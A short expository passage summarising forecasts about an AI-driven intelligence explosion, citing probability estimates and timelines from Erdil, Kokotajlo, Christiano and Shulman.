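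Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can drive such an explosion. In this scenario, AI systems learn to use a fixed stock of chips and human data more efficiently, become better researchers as a result, and perhaps make ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online shop for computer games.

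In 2021, Christiano did not think the arguments justified even a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years. He now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is "very little chance" that such a transition would look smooth.

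Many small ideas can produce very fast change if they come quickly enough, so expecting fast change does not necessarily mean agreeing with Yudkowsky. Shulman argued in 2021 that AI improving AI could produce explosive growth without any single great idea, and Christiano expects the speed to come from automated research.
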